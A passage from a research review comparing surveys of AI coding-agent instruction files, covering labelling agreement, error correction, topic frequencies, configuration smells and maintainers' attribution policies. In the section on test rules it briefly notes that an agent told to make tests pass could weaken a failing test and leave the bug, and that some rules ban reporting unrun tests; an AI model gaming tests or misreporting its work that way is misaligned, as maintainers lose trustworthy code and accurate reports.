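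These differences undermine one of the newer survey's conclusions. Shanto and colleagues found that most files lack sections on security, performance, maintenance, ownership and project overview, and they write that this confirms the earlier finding. Only security and performance are really comparable, and both were about twice as common in the newer survey. *Agent READMEs* has no category for ownership, and 59.0% of its files had a system overview. The kappa of 0.80 shows only that two coders applied the newer list in much the same way, not that the two lists are comparable.

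The census offers a sounder comparison with *Agent READMEs*. Zarzycki had Haiku apply the original 16 categories as well as the new codebook, and tested its labels for the original categories on 324 files that the earlier team had labelled by hand.

### Measuring agreement

For *Agent READMEs*, two people independently labelled 332 files. They assigned 2,227 labels and disagreed on 438, an agreement rate of 80.3%. A third person helped settle the disagreements, leaving 2,069 labels, or about six per file. Shanto and colleagues had two people label 400 files independently and discuss their disagreements. One of them then labelled the remaining 2,987 files alone, so most of that survey's results depend on one person's judgment.

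The 80.3% and the kappa of 0.80 look alike but measure different things. Suppose that two coders decide whether each of 100 sections is about testing. Each says yes to half of them, and they agree on 90. If they had answered at random, they would have agreed on about 50. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

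The 80.3% agreement figure is not corrected for chance, but it also excludes cases where both coders left a label out. With 332 files and 16 categories, the coders each made 5,312 yes-or-no decisions. They disagreed on 438, so they agreed on 91.8%. If the 2,227 labels include every label that either coder assigned, kappa for all categories together is about 0.82. The hand coding in the two surveys therefore seems about equally consistent overall, though agreement may have been much lower in some categories than in others.

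*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of an AI reflection agent, points out that kappa is hard to interpret for rare categories. For example, if two coders search 100 sections for promotional directives and each flags two, but only one section is flagged by both, they agree on 98 sections. Kappa is still only 0.49, because two coders who rarely say yes would agree on most sections by chance.

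One remedy is a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which for a yes-or-no decision is twice the observed agreement minus one. Here it is 0.96. But it would also be 0.96 if each coder had found one promotional section, and not the same one. For something as rare as promotion, the number of cases that both coders found is more informative than either statistic.

Jiang and Nam measured their agreement with each other on the 30 repositories they had used to develop the codes, and their kappa was 0.71. They then gave Gemini the codebook with up to three examples of each code. Gemini labelled every line three times and they used the majority label, which reduces random variation but not mistakes it makes every time. On the same 30 repositories, Gemini's kappa was 0.64 with one author and 0.65 with the other, close to their agreement with each other. Agreement on the other 371 repositories could be lower,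 because the examples in the prompt came from Jiang and Nam's initial analysis.

### The human check of the census

Sonnet's and Opus's labels for 2,151 statements in 43 files agreed with a kappa of 0.76–0.89, depending on the codebook dimension. Haiku's labels, which cover the whole census, matched Sonnet's less closely. Zarzycki therefore bases the headline results on Sonnet's labels for 992 repositories, weighted to represent all the repositories with instruction files.

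Zarzycki also labelled 60 statements personally before seeing the models' answers. The plan was to do 100, but the work took longer than expected. The agreement was much lower than between Sonnet and Opus:

| Decision | Agreement between Zarzycki and the models |
|---|---|
| description or rule, leaving out references | 82–83% |
| subject area (10 options) | 43–50% |
| specific subject (57 options) | 32–37% |

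Agreement on the subject area was well above chance but no higher than 50%. With only 60 statements, the true rate could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower. When references were included as a third kind of statement, kappa was only 0.33–0.40. Zarzycki rarely chose that option and read a list of commands with comments as a rule, because one line in these files often describes, refers and instructs at once. This affects any estimate of how much of the text is directives, since the models classify 17.6% of an average repository's statements as references, and a human reader might count some of those as rules.

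The models did better at extracting statements than at categorizing them. Zarzycki accepted the boundaries of 92% of the 60 statements and the model's short description of the subject for 95%. The models therefore usually seemed to identify what a statement was about, and the disagreement arose when they had to choose one of 57 categories. Some of the difference may be due to the method, since it is easier to accept an existing answer than to reach the same one independently.

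High agreement between Sonnet and Opus shows that the labelling is repeatable, but not that the labels match how a person would understand the categories. Both models come from Anthropic and worked from the same definitions, which they had helped to write. If both label every list of commands as a reference, they will agree on all of those lists even if a human reader would classify them differently.

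The census had only one human reviewer, whose judgments may have been unusual. But models also agreed with each other more than with humans when Zarzycki tested them on the hand-labelled files from *Agent READMEs*, where the human labels were a consensus among three people. Kappa was 0.67–0.80 between models and 0.46–0.52 between models and humans.

Using models from different companies would not necessarily solve the problem, because they can share a tendency to assign too many labels. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 label their 332 files. It assigned 86% of the labels that the human coders had assigned, but 27% of the labels it assigned were ones the coders had not used for those files. It applied the AI Integration label, which covers the agent's role and behavior, to roughly 210 files, including most of the 80 that the coders had identified. Haiku also assigned more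 categories than the human coders did.

A category's percentage can be accurate even when agreement on individual statements is low, because the models may wrongly include as many statements as they wrongly leave out. Sixty statements spread over 57 subjects are too few to show whether this happens. The census figures for broad distinctions, such as between descriptions and rules, are therefore more trustworthy than those for particular subjects. Only the specific subjects can separate maintainer-serving directives from other text, so any estimate of how common these directives are depends on the less trustworthy figures.

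### Correcting for a model that labels too much

If researchers know how often a model makes mistakes, they can estimate what the total would have been without them. The census does this for the 16 categories from *Agent READMEs*, with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

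- p is the corrected share of files that belong to the category.
- q is the share of files to which the model gave the label.
- Se, the sensitivity, is the share of files in the category that the model labels correctly.
- Sp, the specificity, is the share of files outside the category that the model correctly leaves unlabelled.

The model correctly labels a share Se of the files that belong in a category and wrongly labels a share 1 − Sp of the rest. The share of all files it labels is therefore q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp), and solving for p gives the formula above.

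Suppose a model labels 42% of files as having build instructions, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The true share is then p = (0.42 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.22 / 0.70, or about 0.31. Among 1,000 files, about 314 would have build instructions. The model would correctly label 283 of those and wrongly label 137 others, for a total of 420.

In the census, the correction lowers Build and Run from 78.5% of files to 49%, with a 95% interval of 27% to 61%. Human coders had found build instructions in 71% of the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files in *Agent READMEs*, so the correction makes these instructions seem less common in the census than in that study, rather than more common.

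A correction this large implies a very high error rate. Even if Haiku correctly labelled every file with build instructions, it must also have given that label to about 58% of the files without them. One likely reason is that Haiku labelled each section separately, and each file received all of its sections' labels. If a model wrongly applies a label to 8% of sections, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly apply that label to 57% of files with ten sections.

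The correction magnifies small errors in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In the invented example, lowering the specificity from 0.80 to 0.70 reduces the result from 31% to 20%. Zarzycki estimated both rates from only 324 files, which helps explain the wide intervals. Those files were also shorter than the ones in the census. Longer files give the model more chances to add a false label, so 49% may still be too high.

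The formula also assumes that the human labels are correct. A person checking a long file for 16 topics can overlook a single build command, in which case Haiku's extra label would be right. The 49% is best understood as an estimate of what the original coders would have reported for the census files.

The census results based on the 57 subjects lack this correction. Where Zarzycki adjusts Haiku's statement labels, they move closer to Sonnet's, so any errors in Sonnet's labels remain.

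### Three kinds of percentage

Once the labels are in place, there are several ways to express how common something is. Suppose that repository A has 10 statements, 5 of them about building the project, and repository B has 90 statements, none of them about building:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: repositories with at least one build statement | 1 / 2 | 50% |
| Mean content share per repository | (50% + 0%) / 2 | 25% |
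| Pooled content share: build statements among all statements | 5 / 100 | 5% |

Prevalence measures how many projects mention a topic. The mean content share is the average proportion of a project's instructions devoted to the topic, with every project counting equally. The pooled share is the topic's proportion of all the projects' text combined, so long files count for more. Only the two content shares can show how much of the text serves agents or maintainers. Two of the four surveys, *Agent READMEs* and the one by Shanto and colleagues, report neither share.

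Two topics can appear in similar shares of repositories but take up very different amounts of text. Jiang and Nam found information about the technical environment in 72% of repositories and descriptions of what the project and its parts do in 71%. But the technical information made up only 7% of all lines, while the descriptions made up 26%. These line percentages pool all the files, so a few very long files could strongly affect them. The longest file had 11,076 lines, compared with an average of 463.

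The census reports the percentage of repositories that contain each category and the category's average share of a repository's directives. For example, 77.8% of repositories prohibit something, but on average prohibitions make up only 15.8% of a repository's directives.

A category's prevalence also rises with file length. If each statement has a 2% chance of being about security, a file with 10 statements has an 18% chance of mentioning it, and one with 100 statements has an 87% chance. A difference in prevalence between two groups of files may mean only that one group's files are longer. In the census, a tenth of instruction sets have fewer than about 160 words and a tenth have more than about 3,000.

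Some published percentages are of none of these three kinds. *Agent READMEs* reports that Testing makes up 13.94% of the labels on AGENTS.md files. A label counts once whether the file has one line on testing or a hundred, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the content is about testing.

Shanto and colleagues average each category's prevalence across four file formats, weighting the formats equally, so 65 Cursor files count as much as 1,677 AGENTS.md files. By this method, the average for sections on Git and pull request conventions is 43.8%. Counting every file equally raises it to 53.4%. Their proposed template for instruction files labels a category "Required" if its average is at least 50%, and Git and pull request conventions fell short only because few Cursor files cover them.

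Percentages can also refer to a small part of the sample. In the census, 27.2% of files with a rule about pull request descriptions require a test plan. Only 1,345 of the 6,578 files that Zarzycki analysed have such a rule, so the requirement appears in about 366 files, or 5.6% of the total.

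## Build, test, style and architecture guidance

Most of the text in instruction files is task guidance. Every survey found build and test commands, coding conventions and descriptions of the project's structure in a large share of files or repositories, though the percentages vary widely.

### Rules and descriptions in the census

Across the repositories in the census, Zarzycki reports that an average of 52.6% of the statements are rules, 29.8% are descriptions and 17.6% are references to commands or other files. The median instruction set has 818 words, and 98.2% of instruction sets contain at least one rule.

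For subject areas, Zarzycki reports prevalence among repositories:

| Subject area | Repositories with a rule | Repositories with any statement |
|---|---|---|
| Code conventions and quality | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Build, environment and delivery | 72.6% | 87.6% |
| Agent workflow and conduct | 67.3% | 68.5% |
| Documentation | 61.7% | 77.3% |
| Testing | 60.2% | 76.7% |
| Version control and collaboration | 58.0% | 60.9% |
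| Project knowledge | 54.3% | 86.2% |
| Technical domains | 53.2% | 61.6% |
| Agent tooling | 22.6% | 29.1% |

The right-hand column also counts descriptions and references. Nearly a third of repositories give background about the project without any rule on that subject, while repositories that discuss how the agent should work almost always do so in rules.

The order of the areas is less certain than it looks in the table, because the 95% intervals for the top two overlap and agreement between humans and the models on subject areas was low.

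Specific rule subjects are much less common than the broad areas they belong to, and none appears in a majority of repositories. The most common, checking the work before declaring it done, appears in 49.7% of repositories. Rules on writing tests appear in 48.2%, and rules about the instruction files themselves in 44.3%.

Zarzycki does not give the average share of text about each area, so the census shows how many projects write about testing but not how much of their text is about it.

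Some of the variation is related to the kind of project. Repositories in compiled languages, such as C++ and Rust, more often include instructions for building and running the software (odds ratio 1.68). If 70% of projects in other languages had such instructions, that would mean about 80% of projects in compiled languages did. Older repositories more often cover testing, and repositories with more commits in the past year less often include background about the project. In 484 repositories that keep separate text in CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, the share of descriptions was 6.3 percentage points higher in CLAUDE.md.

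### Comparing the surveys

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found testing in 75.9% of the files they labelled by hand, implementation details in 70.8%, architecture in 68.1%, and build and run instructions in 63.0%. An earlier version of the study gave slightly lower figures, such as 62.3% for build and run.

The categories cover varied text. In the testing category, the Compass project's AGENTS.md gives the running time of each group of tests and forbids the agent to cancel them. A browser extension's architecture section lists the packages and requires all business logic to go in `src/core`. The implementation details category includes naming styles and, in one Python project, a rule that source files may contain only ASCII characters.

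The next table compares these results with four other sets of figures. Each figure is the share of files that contain the category. An asterisk marks a category whose definition differs too much to compare with the first three columns of figures.

| Topic | Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, CLAUDE.md study | Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, *Agent READMEs* | Zarzycki, corrected | Shanto and colleagues | Santos and colleagues |
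|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 77.1% | 63.0% | 49% | 78.6% | 33.2%* |
| Testing | 60.5% | 75.9% | 67% | 69.5%* | 35.4%* |
| Implementation details or code style | 71.9% | 70.8% | 69% | 52.0%* | 44.8%* |
| Architecture | 64.8% | 68.1% | 70% | 58.7%* | 72.6%* |
| Project overview | 48.2% | 59.0% | 48% | 44.2%* | 39.0%* |
| Security | 8.7% | 14.8% | 28% | 33.2% | – |
| Performance | 12.7% | 14.5% | 15% | 35.3% | – |

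The first three columns use nearly the same definitions. The census figures are corrected for a model that assigns too many labels. The column for Shanto and colleagues averages their four formats, weighted by number of files, so it differs from the averages they publish.

Coverage of architecture and implementation details varies least across the three comparable surveys, at 65% to 72%, and coverage of build instructions varies most. In the fairest comparison with the census, which leaves out Copilot files, building and testing were both more common in *Agent READMEs*. Testing was in 83% of its files, above the census's 95% interval of 51% to 75%.

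Popular projects have not necessarily stopped explaining how to build their software. When Zarzycki used the newer codebook on the same files, 87.6% of repositories had at least one statement about building, environment or delivery. That area is broader than "Build and Run", and one passing mention is enough to count. The measured share can therefore fall anywhere from about half to seven-eighths of repositories, depending on the definition.

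Security guidance has become more common. It appeared in 8.7% of the CLAUDE.md files from mid-2025 and in an estimated 28% of the census files, and Shanto and colleagues found it in a third of theirs. Longer files may explain part of the rise. The median CLAUDE.md in *Agent READMEs* had 485 words and the median AGENTS.md about 335, compared with 818 for an instruction set in the census. But performance guidance was hardly more common in the census, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues concluded from their figure of 14.8% that developers provide few security guardrails. That conclusion now looks too strong for popular projects, although most still have no security guidance in these files.

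Santos and colleagues report much lower figures for testing and commands because they classified only section titles. In one of their examples, from a project called Marvin, a section titled "Development Guidelines" contains the commands for installing packages and running the tests. It counts as development guidelines, not as testing or commands. Their architecture category also includes sections on folder layout, which Shanto and colleagues count separately and found in 72.8% of files. The 72.6% for architecture therefore doesn't show that projects using Claude Code care unusually much about software design.

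Task guidance also needs frequent revision. Shanto and colleagues examined 5,396 additions and deletions of section headings in the recorded history of 448 instruction files. Headings about building, running and installing accounted for 22% of these changes, more than any other category.

### Cursor rules

A Cursor project can divide its guidance among many small rule files and attach each to certain folders or file types, so that a rule about interface components loads only when the agent works on them. This makes a percentage of files hard to interpret, and Jiang and Nam instead report the share of repositories and the share of lines. They calculate the share of lines from all repositories combined.

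| Theme | Category | Example, paraphrased | Repositories | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Environment | run the `init` command to set up the tool | 72% | 7% |
| Project | Functionality | what the `setup/` folder is for | 71% | 26% |
| Project | Changes | two packages are no longer needed | 17% | 1% |
| Convention | Code style | prefer functional components to classes | 65% | 5% |
| Convention | Language or framework | extend WordPress through its hooks | 64% | 6% |
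| Convention | Structure | put applications in the `apps` folder | 59% | 4% |
| Guideline | Quality assurance | test all integration features | 68% | 10% |
| Guideline | General programming | keep the concerns of modules separate | 65% | 6% |
| Guideline | Communication | give each feature a clear title and description | 64% | 7% |
| Guideline | Performance | cache the results of expensive operations | 43% | 3% |
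| Guideline | Consistency | copy the patterns of similar components | 38% | 1% |
| Guideline | User interface | make every control work from the keyboard | 34% | 2% |
| Guideline | Security | verify form submissions with a one-time code | 34% | 2% |
| Guideline | Dependencies | keep packages isolated from one another | 31% | 1% |
| LLM directive | Behavior | ask questions when context is missing | 36% | 2% |
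| LLM directive | Workflow | tick off finished steps in a scratchpad | 30% | 5% |
| LLM directive | Persona | act as an expert in Python | 18% | under 1% |
| LLM directive | Formatting | write changelog entries in a set form | 16% | 1% |
| LLM directive | Level of detail | leave out tangents | 12% | under 1% |
| Example | Example | a link to a model pull request | 50% | 9% |

Project information makes up 35% of the lines and guidelines 33%. Conventions account for 15%, examples for 9%, and directives aimed specifically at a language model for only 8%. Jiang and Nam conclude that developers mostly use Cursor rules as an extension of ordinary documentation. Some of the rules give advice that, in Jiang and Nam's view, any experienced developer already knows, such as keeping modules separate.

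These line shares also roughly indicate who benefits from the text. Communication, the category for pull-request documentation and issue references, has 7% of the lines, some of which concern planning and notes on the code. Even if all 7% served only the maintainers, the other 93% would be mainly task guidance, with perhaps a few more lines that serve maintainers. The estimate excludes code blocks, which are also mostly task guidance.

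The amount of text varies by programming language. JavaScript projects averaged 102 lines of project information and 92 of guidelines, compared with 59 and 50 for projects in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare each variable's data type. Jiang and Nam suggest that a model can learn more from code with declared types and so needs less explanation. That is plausible, but the sample had only 17 JavaScript projects, and a few long files could produce the same difference.

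In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Cursor and four other editors built around AI (Windsurf, Trae, Qoder and Kiro). They included only projects whose description or README mentioned using such an editor. This left 83 projects, 46 of which used Cursor. They extracted 7,310 rules from the projects' 325 rule files and sorted them into 25 categories. The 99 practitioners they surveyed rated architectural constraints as highly important, but the rules in the projects were mostly about workflow and code formatting.

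This does not necessarily conflict with the surveys that found architecture in about 70% of files, because Cai and colleagues counted rules, which they defined as constraints that the editor can act on. A paragraph describing how the parts of a program fit together is not a rule by that definition. A project can describe its architecture in one long passage, and so count as covering architecture in the other surveys, while most of its rules are about naming and formatting. Cai and colleagues also left out `product.md`, a file on the product's purpose and features that Kiro generates automatically.

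Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) studied much smaller projects in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*. They collected 12,110 `.cursorrules` files, Cursor's older single-file format, from 11,427 repositories. The median repository had 29 commits, and 68.5% of the repositories had a single maintainer. They also categorized by hand the contents of 65 randomly chosen rule files, 51 in the old format and 14 in the newer `.mdc` format. Code quality and engineering practices, project structure and configuration, and maintainability were the most common topics in both groups, while security was less common.

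Jiang and Nam's repositories had an average of 7,064 stars, yet their leading topics were much the same as those in the 65 files from small personal projects. Most surveys filter out such projects, so these files are some of the only evidence on them. They suggest that the emphasis on task guidance is not limited to well-known software, but the sample is too small to give precise frequencies and supports only a broad comparison of themes.

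### What rules about tests require

In the census, 2,586 files have at least one rule on writing tests. Zarzycki had a model break these rules down into their parts and record whether each file required or prohibited them. The percentages below are shares of the 2,586 files, without correction for the model's errors:

| Part of the rule | Files requiring it | Files prohibiting it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests must accompany changes | 28.2% | 1.9% |
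| Particular test frameworks, libraries or helpers | 19.5% | 2.2% |
| Particular scenarios, unusual inputs and errors | 16.8% | 0.1% |
| A new test for every fixed bug | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| Use of mocks | 12.5% | 5.4% |
| Testing of behavior, not internal details | 8.7% | 4.6% |
| Writing the test before the code | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| A minimum share of code that tests must cover | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| Judging whether a test is worth having | 3.6% | 8.1% |
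| No skipping, weakening or deleting of tests | 3.1% | 4.9% |

A mock is a stand-in for part of a program, such as a fake payment service, that lets a test run without the real one. The rules differ on whether to use mocks because they make tests faster but can hide faults in the parts they replace.

The last two rows mostly contain bans. Files in the 8.1% row prohibit trivial tests, such as one that can never fail, and those in the 4.9% row prohibit weakening a test to make it pass. An agent told to make all tests pass could otherwise loosen the failing test and leave the bug in place. Of all 6,578 files Zarzycki analysed, only about 3% ban trivial tests and about 2% ban weakening tests. Even the most common requirement, that tests accompany changes, appears in only about 11%.

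Many of these rules give an agent information it could not easily guess, such as which of several reasonable libraries to use. A general call for thorough testing, however, leaves the agent to decide what counts as thorough.

### How projects phrase their directives

The rule in the imaginary Tidemark library to store water heights as whole millimetres is a plain imperative. Wording it as a requirement ("You must store heights as whole millimetres") or a prohibition ("Never store heights as decimals") would lead to the same code.

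Plain imperatives are the most common form of directive in the census. Mandatory wording appears at least once in 80.9% of instruction sets. Prohibitions are almost as widespread, but they make up less than a sixth of an average repository's directives. Readers who remember these files as mostly "NEVER" and "ALWAYS" have probably noticed the emphatic lines more than the rest. Zarzycki also found that files with more emphatic wording have slightly fewer rules about typical agent mistakes.

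On average, 74.0% of a repository's directives come without an explanation, although 82.9% of repositories explain at least one. Only 10.8% cite an incident or other evidence. An agent that knows why a rule exists might handle an unforeseen case better, but the census did not test this.

In 54.7% of repositories, at least one rule applies at a particular moment, such as before a commit, and 53.7% include an exception to a rule. Vague directives appear in 40.5% of repositories but make up only 3.5% of directives. Projects rarely specify who should follow their rules. A particular agent is named in 8.6% of repositories, and 8.3% address human contributors.

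Shanto and colleagues have a separate category for sections of dos and don'ts, which they found in 80.1% of AGENTS.md files and 90.5% of Copilot files. They classified sections by their main purpose, so these percentages cannot be compared with the census's count of individual prohibitions.

Wording may affect how well rules work. Zhang et al. (2026) ran agents on programming tasks more than 5,000 times and found that the rules that helped on their own were all prohibitions, such as not refactoring unrelated code, while the rules that worsened results were all positive directives. But random rules improved results as much as expert-chosen ones, so a rule's content may matter less than its author expects.

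### Configuration smells

Programmers call a feature of code a "smell" if it often points to a deeper problem. Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to instruction files in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*. They read 14 articles of advice, including documentation by Anthropic and GitHub, and grouped the practices to avoid into six smells. In January 2026 they selected the 100 most-starred applications with an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md and examined one file from each.

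| Smell | How dos Santos and colleagues define or detect it | Files flagged | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | rules that automatic style checkers already enforce | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | 200 lines or more | 42 | – |
| Skill leakage | instructions that only a few tasks need | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | two instructions that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
| Init fossilization | no change since the file's creation | 24 | – |
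| Blind reference | a pointer to a document without saying what it is for | 16 | 14 |

They detected at least one smell in 91 of the 100 files. That total appears to include the 24 detections the manual check later rejected, so the confirmed figure may be a little lower. The true figure could also be higher, because nobody searched the remaining files for smells the model missed.

Several smells are task guidance in the wrong place. The longest file, 1,477 lines for a tool that disguises JavaScript code, includes a list of product features that would fit better in the README. The file for Quickemu, a program for running virtual machines, explains how to add support for another operating system. That is useful to an agent doing that task, but every other session loads it too. Dos Santos and colleagues recommend moving such passages to a skill, a separate file that the agent opens only when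 it needs it. Of the 29 confirmed cases of skill leakage, 10 concerned testing.

Contradictions do more obvious harm, because an agent cannot follow both instructions. Inkline, a library of interface components, had one instruction to put components in `packages/ui/components` and another to create them in `packages/components`.

### Are repeated linter rules useful?

The most common smell is a rule that a linter or formatter could apply automatically. A linter checks code against fixed rules, such as a maximum line length, and a formatter rewrites the code to match. dos Santos and colleagues argue that repeating such a rule in an instruction file adds little, because the tool catches every violation with almost no overhead, while the text takes up space in the prompt and may distract the agent from more important constraints. One of the articles they reviewed calls code style enforcement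 "the biggest trap". They did not measure whether agents worked better without these rules.

The 62% is the share of files containing rules that a linter could enforce, which is not quite what the definition implies. The model that searched for lint leakage received only the instruction file and had no information about whether the project had a linter or which rules were switched on. Some of these rules may not have been enforced any other way.

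Writing a rule down seems to help where no tool enforces it. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues measured agent-written code in two projects before and after each added a rule on four-space indentation. The share of lines breaking the rule fell from 60.8% to 11.0% in a project using Claude Code and from 20.2% to 7.6% in one using Copilot. Because there were only two projects and no comparison group, these drops do not prove that the rule caused the change. Cai and colleagues also found that average compliance rose from 49.1% to 72.1% across 160 additions and changes of rules that a simple script could check.

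Neither result shows that a project with a working formatter should repeat the formatter's settings in its instruction file. A formatter that ran before each commit would have left almost no violations before or after the rule was added. The remaining violations, 11% in one project and 28% on average in the other study, are a reason to use a formatter.

It can still be worth stating a rule that a linter enforces, because the linter finds a mistake only after the agent has made it, and the agent then needs another step to correct it. Unusual conventions are more worth stating than common ones. The lint leakage that dos Santos and colleagues found in Google's `adk-python` includes two-space indentation, whereas Python code usually uses four spaces, so an agent starting a new file might well guess wrong. By contrast, an instruction that only says to "follow code style", one of Zhang's examples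 of a harmful rule, gives the agent nothing specific to apply.

Repeated guidance can also become inconsistent. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections across instruction files in the same repository and found that 16.1% gave different guidance. In the location-tracking application Dawarich, for example, AGENTS.md told agents to check JavaScript with the formatter Prettier, while CLAUDE.md required a different formatter, Biome. A style rule copied from a linter's settings can likewise become outdated, and agents tend to follow the instruction file even when the existing code follows a different style. Including a command to run the linter instead avoids most of this risk because the rules stay in the linter's settings.

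Repeated linter rules still count as task guidance when the question is whom the text serves, because they are meant to get the code right, even if a tool would have done so anyway. The maintainers of `adk-python` later moved their Python style section from AGENTS.md to a skill file, which dos Santos and colleagues take as confirmation that the section was a smell. But the maintainers kept the text, so they seem to have objected only to loading it in every session.

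## Directives that serve the maintainers' review work and policies

In March 2026, the AGENTS.md file of systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, had 42 lines. Most of the file was task guidance, such as which command builds the project. The last two sections were there to help people review contributions, not to help agents write code. In one, the maintainers told agents reviewing a pull request to check out the proposed code in a separate folder and remove it afterwards. In the other, they required contributors to disclose AI tools in commit messages and to have a person review all AI output before submission.

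In the census, most directives of this kind fall under version control and collaboration. That category also covers everyday use of Git, so it is too broad to show how many projects write rules to help their reviewers. Zarzycki also had Haiku split the rules on pull-request descriptions, commit messages and code review into individual requirements. Zarzycki dropped two other subjects because Haiku did not identify them reliably enough.

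### What maintainers ask for

Of the 6,578 files analyzed, 1,345 have a rule on pull-request descriptions, 1,739 on commit messages and 401 on code review. The first column of percentages below comes from Zarzycki, and the other two columns are derived from it.

| Subject | Requirement | Share of files with a rule on the subject | Files | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request | test plan or other evidence that the change works | 27.2% | 366 | 5.6% |
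| Pull request | completed template | 24.2% | 325 | 4.9% |
| Pull request | linked issues or related pull requests | 23.3% | 313 | 4.8% |
| Pull request | set format for the title | 19.3% | 260 | 3.9% |
| Pull request | summary of the change | 17.8% | 239 | 3.6% |
| Pull request | screenshots or recordings | 15.6% | 210 | 3.2% |
| Pull request | disclosure of AI use | 5.7% | 77 | 1.2% |
| Commit | Conventional Commits or a similar header | 36.7% | 638 | 9.7% |
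| Commit | particular commit types | 23.5% | 409 | 6.2% |
| Commit | reference to an issue or pull request | 11.4% | 198 | 3.0% |
| Commit | sign-off, signing or human authorship | 5.9% | 103 | 1.6% |
| Commit | credit for the AI tool | 3.5% | 61 | 0.9% |
| Review | particular reviewers, tools or approval steps | 22.2% | 89 | 1.4% |
| Review | checks for correctness and error handling | 20.2% | 81 | 1.2% |
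| Review | evidence for each finding | 14.5% | 58 | 0.9% |

Conventional Commits is a format in which every commit message starts with a type, such as `fix:` or `feat:`, so that software can sort the changes and draft release notes. It is the most common requirement in the table, but fewer than one file in ten includes it. Most of the pull-request requirements give reviewers information they would otherwise have to ask for. A linked issue shows which problem the change is meant to solve, and a screenshot lets reviewers see a new button without building the program.

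Of the files with a rule on pull-request descriptions, 9.3% require concise ones. Requirements on how an agent may open a pull request or whether it needs permission appear in 8.5%, and prohibitions on the same subject appear in 3.5%.

Haiku also classified whether a file requires, prohibits or only mentions each item, and nobody corrected those classifications. Some look odd, such as the 4.4% of files with pull-request rules that it classified as prohibiting a test plan or evidence of testing. Few maintainers would object to evidence that a change works, so many of these rules probably ban something narrower, such as reporting tests that nobody ran.

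The code-review rules guide an agent that examines other people's changes. DPDK, a toolkit for fast network software, has a proposed AGENTS.md written specifically for AI review tools. When another developer suggested replacing its "do not" orders with positive ones, Hemminger (2026), in *doc: add AGENTS.md for AI code review tools*, replied that many of the prohibitions were there to suppress false positives. Similarly, of the 401 files with review rules in the census, 7.7% tell the agent not to comment on style, slightly more than the 7.0% that ask it to check style.

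### How the denominator can mislead

The table's first column of percentages covers only files that have a rule on the subject. The 5.7% that require disclosure of AI use in pull requests are therefore 77 of 1,345 files, or 1.2% of all 6,578.

Percentages of different totals can rank subjects in the wrong order. Requirements to cite an issue in the commit message appear in 198 files, and requirements on reviewers, tools and approval steps appear in 89. Yet the commit requirement has the lower percentage, 11.4% against 22.2%, because its percentage is of 1,739 files and the review requirement's is of 401.

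Conditional percentages are also unreliable for tracking change. If another 1,345 projects each added a single pull request rule, telling agents to fill in the template, the share requiring disclosure would fall from 5.7% to about 2.9%, even though no project had dropped its disclosure rule.

Conditional percentages are useful for showing what maintainers care about once they have decided to write about pull requests, because files with no such rule are irrelevant to that question. But 77 files is few enough for labelling errors to matter. If Haiku wrongly found a disclosure requirement in 1% of the 1,345 files, about 13 of the 77 would be mistakes.

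### Whether to credit the AI

Maintainers disagree about whether a commit should name the AI tool that helped write it. Of the repositories with commit-message rules, 7.5% prohibit AI attribution (95% interval 6.3% to 8.9%), while 59 repositories require it. About 129 files prohibit it and 61 require it. The balance is reversed for pull requests, where 5.8% of repositories with rules on descriptions require disclosure and 1.9% prohibit it.

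The Kubernetes project, which makes software for running applications across many computers, has two compatible rules: contributors must disclose AI use in the pull-request description, and they must not credit AI in the commit. *Updates to the AI usage policy* (Cosgrove, 2026), published in April, gives the steering committee's reasons. Contributors must sign a license agreement, and an AI cannot sign one, so it cannot be a co-author. The committee also banned `Assisted-by` trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of a commit message that do not claim authorship, because a company could use them to advertise that Kubernetes uses and endorses its paid product. Cosgrove wrote that this had already begun to happen.

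Brendan Burns, a contributor, asked why Kubernetes accepted pull requests from Dependabot, a program that updates a project's dependencies, but not from GitHub Copilot. Benjamin Elder, speaking personally, presumed that Dependabot's updates were acceptable because they are mechanical and involve no creative work. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026) puts more weight on accountability. If something breaks, a person has to understand the change and be able to fix it.

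Linux kernel developers debated the same question in July 2026, in a thread that includes Maiolino (2026), *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. Christian Brauner called the kernel's `Assisted-by` lines noise and argued that there is no reason to keep the information in the permanent history if it is mainly useful during review. Laurent Pinchart also saw little value in the lines but still wanted submitters to disclose AI use where reviewers would see it, outside the permanent history. That approach is close to the Kubernetes rule.

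Other groups allow a trailer but not co-authorship. Scientific Python recommends the kernel's convention in its contributor guidelines and says a model must never add itself as a co-author, because the contributor remains responsible for the code. A model must also never add a `Signed-off-by` line, which a person uses to certify their right to submit the code.

In the census, however, the split is mainly between projects rather than within them, as it is in Kubernetes. Zarzycki found that most projects requiring disclosure in pull requests do not prohibit attribution in commits.

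The count of 129 bans and 61 requirements may also exaggerate the opposition to attribution in commits, because some coding agents add an attribution trailer by default. A project that dislikes the trailer has to write a ban, while one that likes it can leave its instruction file alone. The counts therefore do not show that maintainers oppose attribution by two to one. Most projects with instruction files have no rule on it either way.

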